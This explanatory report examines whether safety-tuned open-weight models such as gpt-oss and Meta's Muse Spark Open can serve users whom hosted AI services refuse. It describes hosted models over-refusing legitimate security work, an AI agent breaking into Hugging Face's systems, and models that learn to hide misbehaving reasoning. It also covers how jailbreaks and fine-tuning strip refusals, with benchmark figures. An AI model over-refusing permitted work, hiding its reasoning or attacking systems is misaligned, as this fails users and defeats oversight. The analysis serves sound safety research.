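# Safety-tuned open-weight models as an alternative for users whom hosted AI services refuse

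## Open weights, refusals and the idea behind the strategy

Safety-tuned open-weight models are AI models that a developer trains to refuse harmful requests and then publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. People can use hosted models such as ChatGPT and Claude only through a company's servers, where the company can filter, log or cut off their use. When a hosted model refuses a request, the user can turn to an open-weight model whose developer made little effort to make it safe. One proposed answer is for leading developers to publish their own open models with built-in safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025 and Meta did with Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Such releases might draw people away from less safe models, or they might mainly add to what anyone can download.

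### What weights are and what a download allows

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine, which is about right except that nobody sets them by hand. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 61 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and a fast home connection can download that in an hour or two. Open weights are different from open source, a term that CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, uses for models whose source code is public, though some models are both.

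Anyone with the weights file can run the model on their own hardware, offline if they like, so nothing they type has to be sent elsewhere. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, to suit a narrow job. They can also edit the weights directly. Businesses value these freedoms for ordinary reasons of cost, privacy and control, but the freedoms also let users weaken any safeguards the developer trained into the model.

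They also explain why the developer loses control of a copy once someone downloads it. The developer can't monitor how the copy is used, because the prompts and answers stay on the user's machine. When a company finds a flaw in a hosted model, it changes the version on its own servers, and every customer gets the fix with the next request. With an open-weight model, it can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old file still works. The developer can also delete the file from its own page, but others who hold copies can upload them again. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note how quickly such copies spread. OpenAI concedes that determined attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models to get around refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access afterwards. A licence can still forbid certain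 uses, but the developer has to find out about them before it can enforce the licence.

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the model for them. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* mentions that several such providers offered Meta's model at launch. These providers can filter and log conversations, much as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but each decides whether to do so, and a customer who dislikes its policy can switch providers or download the weights.

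### What can refuse a user

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request, and over-refuses when that request was harmless or legitimate. Over-refusal is common in computer security because the same words can serve attack and defence. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, gives the example of asking a model to exploit a software bug. He says this can prove that the bug is real and worth fixing, but can also give an attacker a way in.

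To the user a refusal looks like one event, but on a hosted service it can come from any of several places:

- **The model's training.** The developer trains the model to decline certain kinds of request, so the tendency to refuse sits in the weights themselves. Developers may also keep hazardous material out of the training data, which limits what the model can answer as opposed to what it will answer.
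- **Filters around the model.** These are separate programs on the company's servers. Some are safety classifiers, models that label prompts or answers as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. Others redirect traffic: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost*.
- **Account rules.** The company can ban a customer, or open more of the model to customers it has checked. OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic a Cyber Verification Program, both for security professionals. Verified users meet fewer automatic refusals, though InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) relays complaints that the same request can bring a full answer one day and a flat refusal another.

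OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for assessing severe risks. It lists three claims a developer might make about malicious users: that they cannot get dangerous help from the model (robustness), that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm (usage monitoring), or that the people with access will not misuse it (trust-based access). A hosted service can combine these protections, so that when one fails another may still prevent the harm or raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this defence in depth.

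A download includes only the first kind of safeguard. The classifiers, the logs and the list of banned customers stay on the company's servers, and anyone who wants their equivalent has to build it. OpenAI makes this point to businesses that adopt gpt-oss. It also called its safety document a model card rather than a system card, because other people will build the systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe.

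### The chain of conditions

The hope behind a safety-tuned release is that it will catch people on their way to something worse. Researchers and companies use several words for that movement; "displacement" here means the move of refused or restricted users from a hosted model to a less safeguarded one. For the release to reduce harm by catching them, five things have to be true:

1. Refused users leave the hosted service, at least for the task in question.
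2. Some of them would otherwise pick a less safe open model.
3. They pick the safety-tuned model instead.
4. Its safeguards stay in place for most of them.
5. The release does not give dangerous users more than they already had.

An ordinary example shows how each can hold or fail. Suppose a woman who manages email security at a mid-sized company wants to test her filter against phishing, messages that pose as a bank or a colleague to steal passwords. She asks a hosted model to write two hundred new examples so she can see how many get through. The model refuses, since a criminal could have typed the same request. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes similar real cases, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a software team's security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker.

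If the test is due on Friday and rewording the request doesn't help, she will probably leave the hosted service. But she might apply for verified access, or try again the next morning and have better luck. Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known public library of open models, both switched models and gained trusted access in July 2026. An agent built with OpenAI technology had broken into its systems, and leading American models declined to analyse the data from the attack. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. OpenAI then brought the company into its trusted-access programme, CNA reported. A refusal can therefore be temporary, and the developer of a hosted model can sometimes undo it without releasing any weights.

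Some users would leave hosted services even if they were never refused. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of the security firm CrowdFense, told Begeek that his team prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities because it does not want a sensitive flaw to leak through a cloud service. Price is another reason to switch. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) estimates that GLM-5.2 costs about half as much to run as the leading American models it competes with. A safety-tuned open model might suit these users well, since it also runs locally and may be cheap, but someone who left because of refusals has less reason to want another model that refuses.

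It is harder to know where the woman with the email filter would otherwise have gone, though a less safe alternative does exist. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber and dual-use-biology tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But she might instead have written the messages by hand, bought a commercial phishing test or tried a different hosted service. In any of those cases, the new release would give her an open model she would not otherwise have used, rather than divert her from a less safe one.

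Whether she picks the safety-tuned model depends on its quality, her hardware, what her employer allows, and above all whether it will write the messages. If a filter on the company's servers blocked her original request, the same developer's open model may answer, because it comes without that filter. It may well refuse her again if the refusal came from training. OpenAI, for example, designed gpt-oss to follow its safety policies by default. She cannot easily tell which kind of refusal she got, so she will probably find out by trying the open model.

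If the model writes most of the messages, she has no reason to tamper with it, and its safeguards stay in place for whatever she or her colleagues ask next. If it refuses every third one, she may look for a stripped version, a copy that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. The condition is about what most of the diverted users do, so it can hold even though stripped versions exist, but it would fail if those versions became popular among these users.

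The last condition concerns other people who can download the same model, such as a fraudster. He gains nothing if he already had an open model that wrote equally convincing phishing messages. If the new one is better at imitating a particular bank's style in Portuguese, or can run the whole campaign with little supervision, he does gain something, and the woman's good conduct does not offset that gain.

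The shares of users who meet each of the first four conditions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 refused users, 40% leave, half of those would have gone to a less safe model, half of these choose the safety-tuned one, and 80% of the choosers leave its safeguards alone. That comes to 80 people, or 8% of the original group, even though none of the shares is especially low. The shares also depend on one another. People who leave because refusals annoy them are probably the least likely to choose a model that refuses, and the most likely to strip its safeguards if they do. The benefit of diverting 80 users also can't be compared directly with the help a release gives a fraudster or a would-be poisoner, since a few such people might do more damage than many careless ones. The field has separate terms for discussing that risk.

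### Marginal risk, absolute risk and two danger thresholds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. If three open models can already write persuasive phishing messages, a fourth of the same quality adds little marginal risk, but its absolute risk is the same as if it had been the first.

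Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The second question is a marginal comparison, and Özcan and colleagues object that such comparisons rest on "a moving target". Each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small additions can add up to a large increase in what open models can do, even if no single developer has added much.

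The fixed levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing routes to such harm. In biology and chemistry, that means giving meaningful help in making known threats to novices, who have only basic relevant training. In cybersecurity, it means removing the bottlenecks that keep attacks from scaling, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model has Critical capability if it opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human involvement. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model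 during development.

At least in biology, OpenAI's definition of High is partly relative. It compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, a baseline that later releases do not change. OpenAI also allows marginal reasoning in one case. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer.

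These definitions date from April 2025, four months before gpt-oss. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework because its newest models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

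## What OpenAI and Meta have released, and the reasons they gave

Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not published an open-weight language model since GPT-2, an early text generator. Meta had been publishing its Llama models for years, which had won it many fans in the software world, according to TIME.

### Llama and Meta's turn to closed models

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (2024) and called the largest version the first open-source model at the frontier, the level of the best models then available. The Indian Express (2026) reported that the Llama models came with a licence Meta wrote, and Fortune (2025) noted that many people argue the models don't meet the strict definition of open source.

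Zuckerberg argued publicly that open release would keep power over AI from collecting in a few companies. For business reasons, he also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system "where they can restrict what we build" (quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*). TIME reported that people in AI safety objected that open releases had already led to harms such as deepfakes and could lead to much worse, but Zuckerberg thought most of these worries were unfounded.

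A year later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg was more cautious. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", given the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. By then, Llama 4 had drawn wide criticism after its launch in April 2025, and Zuckerberg had hired Alexandr Wang to lead a new unit, Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 the unit launched Muse Spark, Meta's first proprietary model, and offered it only in Meta's own products.

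Wang gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that the model set off internal alerts during development, including over possible biological risks. Wang said that Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it runs a model in its own product, but that this is "much harder" once the model is open. Meta may also have had a commercial reason. According to The Indian Express, it turned to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

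### Four models in fourteen months

OpenAI and Meta released four general-purpose open-weight models between August 2025 and October 2026. The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), The Indian Express and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

| Model | Release | Total weights | Weights in use per token | Licence | What it needs to run |
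|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | Apache 2.0 | 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 | One 80 GB graphics processor |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Under 20 GB of memory |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | Muse Model License | Two Mac Studios with up to 512 GB each |

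Three of these models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks to process each token (a word or a piece of one). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different sub-networks. Muse Glimmer is a dense model, which uses every weight for every token. It therefore does about six times as much arithmetic per token as gpt-oss-120b, but takes up far less memory.

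Whether someone can run a model at home depends largely on how much memory it needs. A good laptop has enough for gpt-oss-20b, and a gaming PC has enough for Muse Glimmer. The larger gpt-oss model needs a data-centre graphics processor, so most individuals would rent one or use a hosting company.

**gpt-oss.** OpenAI planned to launch its open model in July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests, especially of "high-risk areas". *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes the research leader Aidan Clark, who said the company sets a high standard for open releases. "This one can't be deprecated," he wrote, meaning that OpenAI could not retire it later as it retires hosted models. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models on 5 August under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change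 and sell the software, and added its own usage policy.

OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight model since the two from 2025. The entries from 22 September to 4 November 2026 on its list of releases are for products such as GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator, and none mentions open weights. On 17 November the company announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it offers through ChatGPT and its API, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Anyone who wants an open model from OpenAI is therefore probably still choosing between those two from 2025.

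Meta released **Muse Glimmer** on 10 August 2026, more than a year after its last open model. Meta trained it partly on the output of the much larger Muse Spark models, a technique called distillation. The model would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but storing each weight in about four bits reduced this to below 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta designed it for local agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as managing a calendar or sorting files, without a connection to a data centre.

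**Muse Spark Open.** On 15 October Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched in August. The open version has extra safety training because it has to work without the guardrails of a hosted system, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta says it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and found that the model met the company's own thresholds for release. This is a change from Wang's position in June, when he stressed how hard such risks are to manage in an open model. The extra training is part of how Meta manages them, but other people can alter that training because they have the weights.

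At one byte per weight, Muse Spark Open takes up about 816 gigabytes, so it needs two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Meta presents this as a way to run an advanced model at home, and it probably is for a few enthusiasts and small firms. Most others will probably use a hosting company.

### Revenue limits and fine-tuning tools

Meta describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Financial Express, a business must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling API access to the model or to derivative outputs if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over the previous twelve months. Developers may still train their own variants and use the model to teach smaller ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses permissive licences with no such limit.

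The limit therefore mainly affects hosting companies. The security manager with the email filter could run Muse Spark Open for her phishing test even if her employer earned far more than $20 million, as long as the company didn't sell access to the model. A large host must first reach an agreement with Meta, which might let Meta ask for safeguards or monitoring. OpenAI has no similar opportunity with companies that host gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. But Financial Express' account doesn't suggest that Meta uses the limit for safety, and the newspaper interprets it as a way to stop cloud competitors from profiting freely from Meta's research.

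Meta also made the model easy to modify. TorchTitan, a training platform built on the PyTorch machine-learning library that Meta created, supported Muse Spark Open from the day of release. It offers supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. A hospital could use these tools to adapt the model to its records, and someone else could use them to train away refusals. OpenAI likewise pointed developers to fine-tuning guides when it launched gpt-oss. Few businesses would want an open model they couldn't adapt, so a company that hopes for wide use has good reason to supply the tools, even if people can also use them to weaken the model's safeguards.

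### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's launch statement for gpt-oss is mostly about practical benefits. Organisations can run the models on their own hardware, adapt them to specialised data and choose their own balance of performance, cost and speed. OpenAI had worked with early partners including AI Sweden, the telecoms group Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses such as running a model on-site for data security. It also hoped to reach emerging markets and smaller organisations that lack the budget or flexibility for proprietary models, and to help outside researchers with safety work.

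On the same day, OpenAI made a more political case in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025). The company calls AI models "a form of soft power" and argues that the country whose models are most widely adopted will shape the standards that others follow. It wants governments to build on "US-led rails" and expects open weights to give "swing states" an incentive to choose democratic over autocratic AI. The passage doesn't name China, though China is the obvious rival. OpenAI also compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers, because each developer's improvements make the shared tool more useful to the rest. It adds that some governments cannot use an outside cloud service or let data leave the country, and that a downloadable model would suit them.

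OpenAI also had commercial reasons. It says its open models complement its hosted ones, and directs developers who need images, built-in tools or close integration to the hosted platform. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) presented the release as OpenAI's attempt to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself.

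Altman wrote more bluntly about competition in an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do so before Stability AI or another company did. He expected such a release to discourage rivals from releasing similarly capable models and make it hard for new companies to raise money. The email became public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. Altman had less reason to make his motives sound better when writing to colleagues than in a launch statement. But he wrote the email almost three years before gpt-oss, about a model that OpenAI never released, so it can't show what the company wanted in 2025.

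### Zuckerberg's essay and Meta's reasons

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words, on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer. He proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026). He argued that the greatest danger from AI is that one company or government gains too much control over it, and that if advanced AI is widely distributed, nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. Griffin and Wagner, in *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, report that he rejected the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power", and they interpret this as a challenge to the vision of OpenAI and Anthropic. He added that history gives little support to the hope that an absolute power will be benevolent.

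Zuckerberg argues that a release makes the world safer because it spreads capability. This is very different from the hope that users will choose a safeguarded model instead of turning to something worse. Someone worried about fraudsters or would-be poisoners sees the same spread as a danger, since those people can download the model too. The two sides disagree about whether misuse by many people or domination by a few is the greater danger, and strong safeguards on an open model would not settle that. A balance of power between companies and governments also does little to stop a single person who wants to cause harm, unless the defenders gain more from the new models than that person does.

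On misuse, Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Only days earlier, one of Meta's models had hacked another company, according to the headline of *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

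Competition with China was the other theme that day, and it is the main theme of *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026). Zuckerberg wrote on X that foreign developers have an advantage because American ones face many more restrictions on training data. He asked the US government to reduce those restrictions and said that blocking access to foreign open models would not be an effective solution. When Muse Spark Open followed in October, Meta claimed that it could match or beat leading Chinese models in some areas, and Wang ended his announcement with "america!" and a flag (ETV Bharat, *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition*, 2026). Wang expects developers in China to use the model too, and welcomes that.

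The launch post for Muse Spark Open contains little of this. In it, Meta mentions the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and says that open releases help safety work advance across the field. CNA notes that businesses may need a lot of computing power and expertise to run such a model at scale.

### The model Meta keeps closed

Three days before it opened Muse Spark, Meta announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Meta is keeping both models closed. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

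The security reason fits what he said in June about biological risks. "Performance" is harder to interpret. It may mean that Meta wants to keep an advantage over its competitors, an ordinary motive for a company that plans to spend at least $125 billion on capital investment in 2026.

Keeping Wonder closed is hard to reconcile with the essay. Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if Meta's competitors kept their most powerful models secret, TechCentral.ie reports. He hasn't strictly contradicted himself, because customers may still be able to use a closed model, so it isn't necessarily secret. But if safety depends on a balance of power, the strongest models matter most, and Meta alone controls those. In practice, its policy resembles that of OpenAI, which also kept its best model closed. The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller hosted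 models at the time.

A user who leaves a hosted service for either company's open model should therefore expect a weaker model than the company's best. The difference may not matter to someone who wants two hundred phishing examples, but it matters more in long security investigations, where a user may compare the open model with the strongest Chinese one as well as with the service that refused.

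### Whether anyone mentioned refused users

Neither company said it released these models for users whom hosted services refuse. OpenAI's two statements of August 2025 and Meta's launch post of October 2026 don't mention such users, and press accounts of Zuckerberg's essay don't include them among his arguments. The idea that safety-tuned open models could serve these users comes mostly from others, who can point to cases such as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2.

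Some of the stated reasons resemble the case for offering refused users a safety-tuned alternative. OpenAI wants undecided countries to build on American models instead of autocratic ones, so it also hopes to divert users, but on the basis of a model's national origin. In his email, Altman reasoned similarly that an open release would take the place of one somebody else would have made. Zuckerberg complained in 2024 that a competitor could restrict what Meta builds. A refused user also depends on another company's rules, but Zuckerberg meant the terms of whole platforms, not a chatbot's refusals.

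If the national strategy works, it could still produce some of the safety benefit as a side effect. A ministry that picks gpt-oss over a Chinese model because it trusts American technology also gets OpenAI's safety training, even if it doesn't care about that. But the ministry never had a problem with refusals, so adoption by governments and businesses would be weak evidence about what refused users do. Neither company proposed a way to measure how many of those users switch in its launch statement.

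## Safeguards trained into the weights, and how the models behave as downloaded

OpenAI built safeguards into the weights of gpt-oss by filtering its pretraining data, then training the model to refuse harmful requests and to prioritize some instructions over others.

### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. OpenAI started with trillions of tokens, mostly on science, coding and general knowledge, and filtered them to remove harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters from GPT-4o, an earlier hosted model. The filtered text contained fewer dangerous passages, so a model trained on it should know less about those subjects.

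It is hard to tell how much this filtering contributed, because in its account of pre-training OpenAI doesn't say how much text it removed or compare gpt-oss with a version trained on unfiltered text. OpenAI also taught the model to search the web with a browsing tool, so a user who connects it to the internet may be able to supply some of what the filters removed. Whether the gaps survive further training by someone else is a separate question.

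Filtering alone doesn't make a model refuse, so OpenAI also used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. The model card names the method but doesn't describe its steps. In the general version of the method, the developer starts with the policy and a set of prompts, some harmful and some innocent. A model given the policy writes out its reasoning and an answer to each prompt, and another model checks the results against the policy. The developer keeps the good examples and trains the new model on them with the policy text left out, so the new model has to learn the policy instead of looking it up. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, using a grader that has access to the policy to score the new model's answers.

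After this training, the model needs only the user's request as input. It reasons about whether the policy allows an answer, then complies, helps with part of the task or refuses. Given the request for two hundred phishing messages, it might recognise that they could be used for fraud and consider the claim that they will test an email filter before deciding. This reasoning handles unfamiliar wording better than a list of forbidden phrases would. But the model can't check whether the woman manages email security, so a fraudster who makes the same claim may get the same answer.

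OpenAI did not directly train gpt-oss to avoid "bad thoughts" in its reasoning, because its researchers had found that models trained this way could learn to hide such thoughts while still misbehaving. The reasoning can therefore contain language that OpenAI's safety policies would keep out of an answer, and OpenAI tells developers not to show it to their customers unfiltered. Someone who runs the model at home can read all of it, including any harmful content the model wrote before refusing in its final answer.

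OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy. The model's chat format labels each message with a role. A company that hosts the model can write the system message, a business that builds an app on it can write the developer message, and the app's customer writes the user message. OpenAI trained the model on examples in which these messages conflicted, so that it would follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. If a bank uses the developer message to forbid revealing account details and a customer tells the model to ignore that rule, the model should still follow the rule.

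The hierarchy helps businesses control what their customers can do, but it offers little protection against whoever owns the machine. Someone who runs gpt-oss locally can write the system message as well as the request. The security manager could use the system message to explain that she has permission to test the filter, and the fraudster could write the same thing. The model's training to refuse would still apply to his request, because it doesn't depend on anyone adding a rule.

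### What Meta trained into its open models

Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the smaller of its two open models, describes a similar combination of examples and rewards. For supervised fine-tuning, Meta used curated examples of correct behaviour. Many concern agents and show, for instance, how to stay within the permissions a user has granted or ignore hostile instructions hidden in a document. In reinforcement learning, Meta penalised policy violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. In principle, the reward for helpful answers discourages over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything would not receive it.

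Meta also generated artificial training examples about privacy, which teach the model to recognise sensitive data, share no more than a task requires and work on the user's own device where possible. This training mainly protects the user, for example when an agent reads their email, and does little to stop a user who wants to harm somebody else.

The two safety benchmarks in the card also concern agents and privacy. On CI Memories, a privacy test, Muse Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 53.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. On Siren AgentDojo, which measures how often attacks on an agent succeed, the rates were 28.4% for Muse Glimmer, 25.6% for Gemma and 40.3% for Qwen. Gemma was safer than Muse Glimmer on both tests by Meta's figures, although The Indian Express reported that Muse Glimmer beat both rivals on safety. Muse Glimmer scored higher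 than Gemma on the usefulness measures that accompany the tests.

Neither benchmark tests what happens when the user asks for something harmful. Meta says it evaluated refusals of harmful requests and responses to borderline ones, but the card gives no rates for either. Meta also says that for common uses it tested systems in which safeguards filtered Muse Glimmer's prompts and responses. Results from those systems may make the model look safer than it is on its own. Meta recommends that anyone deploying Muse Glimmer add guardrails.

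Muse Spark Open belongs to a family of models that Meta first safeguarded as a hosted service. Meta says it taught earlier models to respond to specific scenarios one by one, which was hard to scale. Because Muse Spark can reason, Meta instead turned its safety guidelines into written, testable statements to govern the model's behaviour. This seems similar to deliberative alignment, though Meta may train on its guidelines differently.

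When Meta launched the hosted model, it attributed the model's strong refusals on biological and chemical weapons to filtered training data, safety training and guardrails around the model. Muse Spark Open lacks those guardrails, and Meta's launch post confirms that it received the extra safety training PyTorch reported. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) gives another reason for the extra safety training, which is that other people can modify such a model and deploy it on their own.

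Meta doesn't explain in the launch post how it did the extra training. It may have used more examples and rewards of the kind it used for Muse Glimmer, or a method designed for open weights. Meta says the results show "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but in its safety statement it gives no refusal rates and doesn't claim that the safeguards are harder to remove. It refers readers to a model card and to an evaluation report that it planned to publish later for detailed results.

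Results from the hosted service aren't a good substitute for tests of the open version. In its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta claims that Muse Spark complied with fewer cyber-misuse requests than its peers, but concedes that it is susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks when it works as an agent. These are prompts written to get around a model's refusals and revised in response to its earlier answers. A hosted service may ban a user for repeated attempts, but an attacker with the weights can keep trying indefinitely, so this weakness probably matters more in the open version unless the additional training fixed it.

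### How often unmodified gpt-oss refused

OpenAI published much more detail about gpt-oss. It tested both model sizes on requests for content its policies forbid and used language models to grade the responses. The score is the share of responses the graders did not consider unsafe, so a score of 0.90 means one response in ten broke the relevant policy.

The older of OpenAI's two test sets, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, is now too easy to be informative. The larger gpt-oss model scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category, and o4-mini, the hosted model OpenAI used for comparison, did about as well. OpenAI therefore built a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, from multi-turn conversations that look more like real use and are less straightforward than a single forbidden question.

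OpenAI tested jailbreaks with StrongReject, which inserts a known jailbreak into a harmful request. The table shows some of the Production Benchmarks categories and all four jailbreak categories.

| Test and category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production: illicit, non-violent | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Production: illicit, violent | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 |
| Production: threatening harassment | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 |
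| Production: self-harm intent | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.862 |
| Jailbreak: non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Jailbreak: violence | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Jailbreak: abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Jailbreak: sexual content | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.974 |

The larger gpt-oss model beat o4-mini in nine of the eleven Production Benchmarks categories, tied in one, and lost in violent illicit advice. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have given its open model weaker refusal training than a hosted model of similar ability. But the comparison covers only the models' own refusals, not the further protections around OpenAI's hosted products.

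All three models are weakest on non-violent illicit advice, which probably includes requests for phishing messages. The larger gpt-oss model gave an unsafe response in about 31% of these conversations. That rate might be enough for the security manager, but it would also be enough for a fraudster willing to start a few conversations. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so the figure doesn't mean that gpt-oss complies with 31% of all such requests.

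The models did better against jailbreaks than on the Production Benchmarks, probably because the jailbreak test, StrongReject, applies well-known tricks to fairly direct requests, while a long conversation can approach a forbidden subject gradually. Good StrongReject results are evidence about resistance to known jailbreaks, and a new jailbreak might succeed much more often.

Both gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini on most tests of the instruction hierarchy. The larger model scored 0.780 at resisting users who tried to make it say "access granted" against a system message, compared with 0.917 for o4-mini. It scored 0.832 at keeping its system message secret, compared with 0.993 for o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that developers using gpt-oss may not be able to stop jailbreaks by adding rules to the system message as effectively as OpenAI can with o4-mini. It adds that developers can fine-tune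 gpt-oss to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, though that takes more skill than writing a rule.

OpenAI's scores don't measure how often gpt-oss turns down legitimate work, which is what many refused users complain about. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.000, even though the security manager would have no use for it.

### Chinese open models as downloaded

A refused user who doesn't choose an American open model may well choose a Chinese one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published in September 2025, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded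 to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The American reference models responded to 8%.

The 8% combines results for the American models, so it doesn't show how gpt-oss did on its own. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives compliance rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models, on requests that included phishing and malware. The DeepSeek range doesn't quite match NIST's 94%, perhaps because the two sources divide the tests differently. If the American range covers all four models, gpt-oss complied with at most 12% of requests. TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but that can hardly apply to GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.

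CAISI did this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the government had an interest in the outcome. That interest seems unlikely to explain a difference of 86 percentage points, but the choice of jailbreak might explain some of it, since a jailbreak that defeats one model may fail on another.

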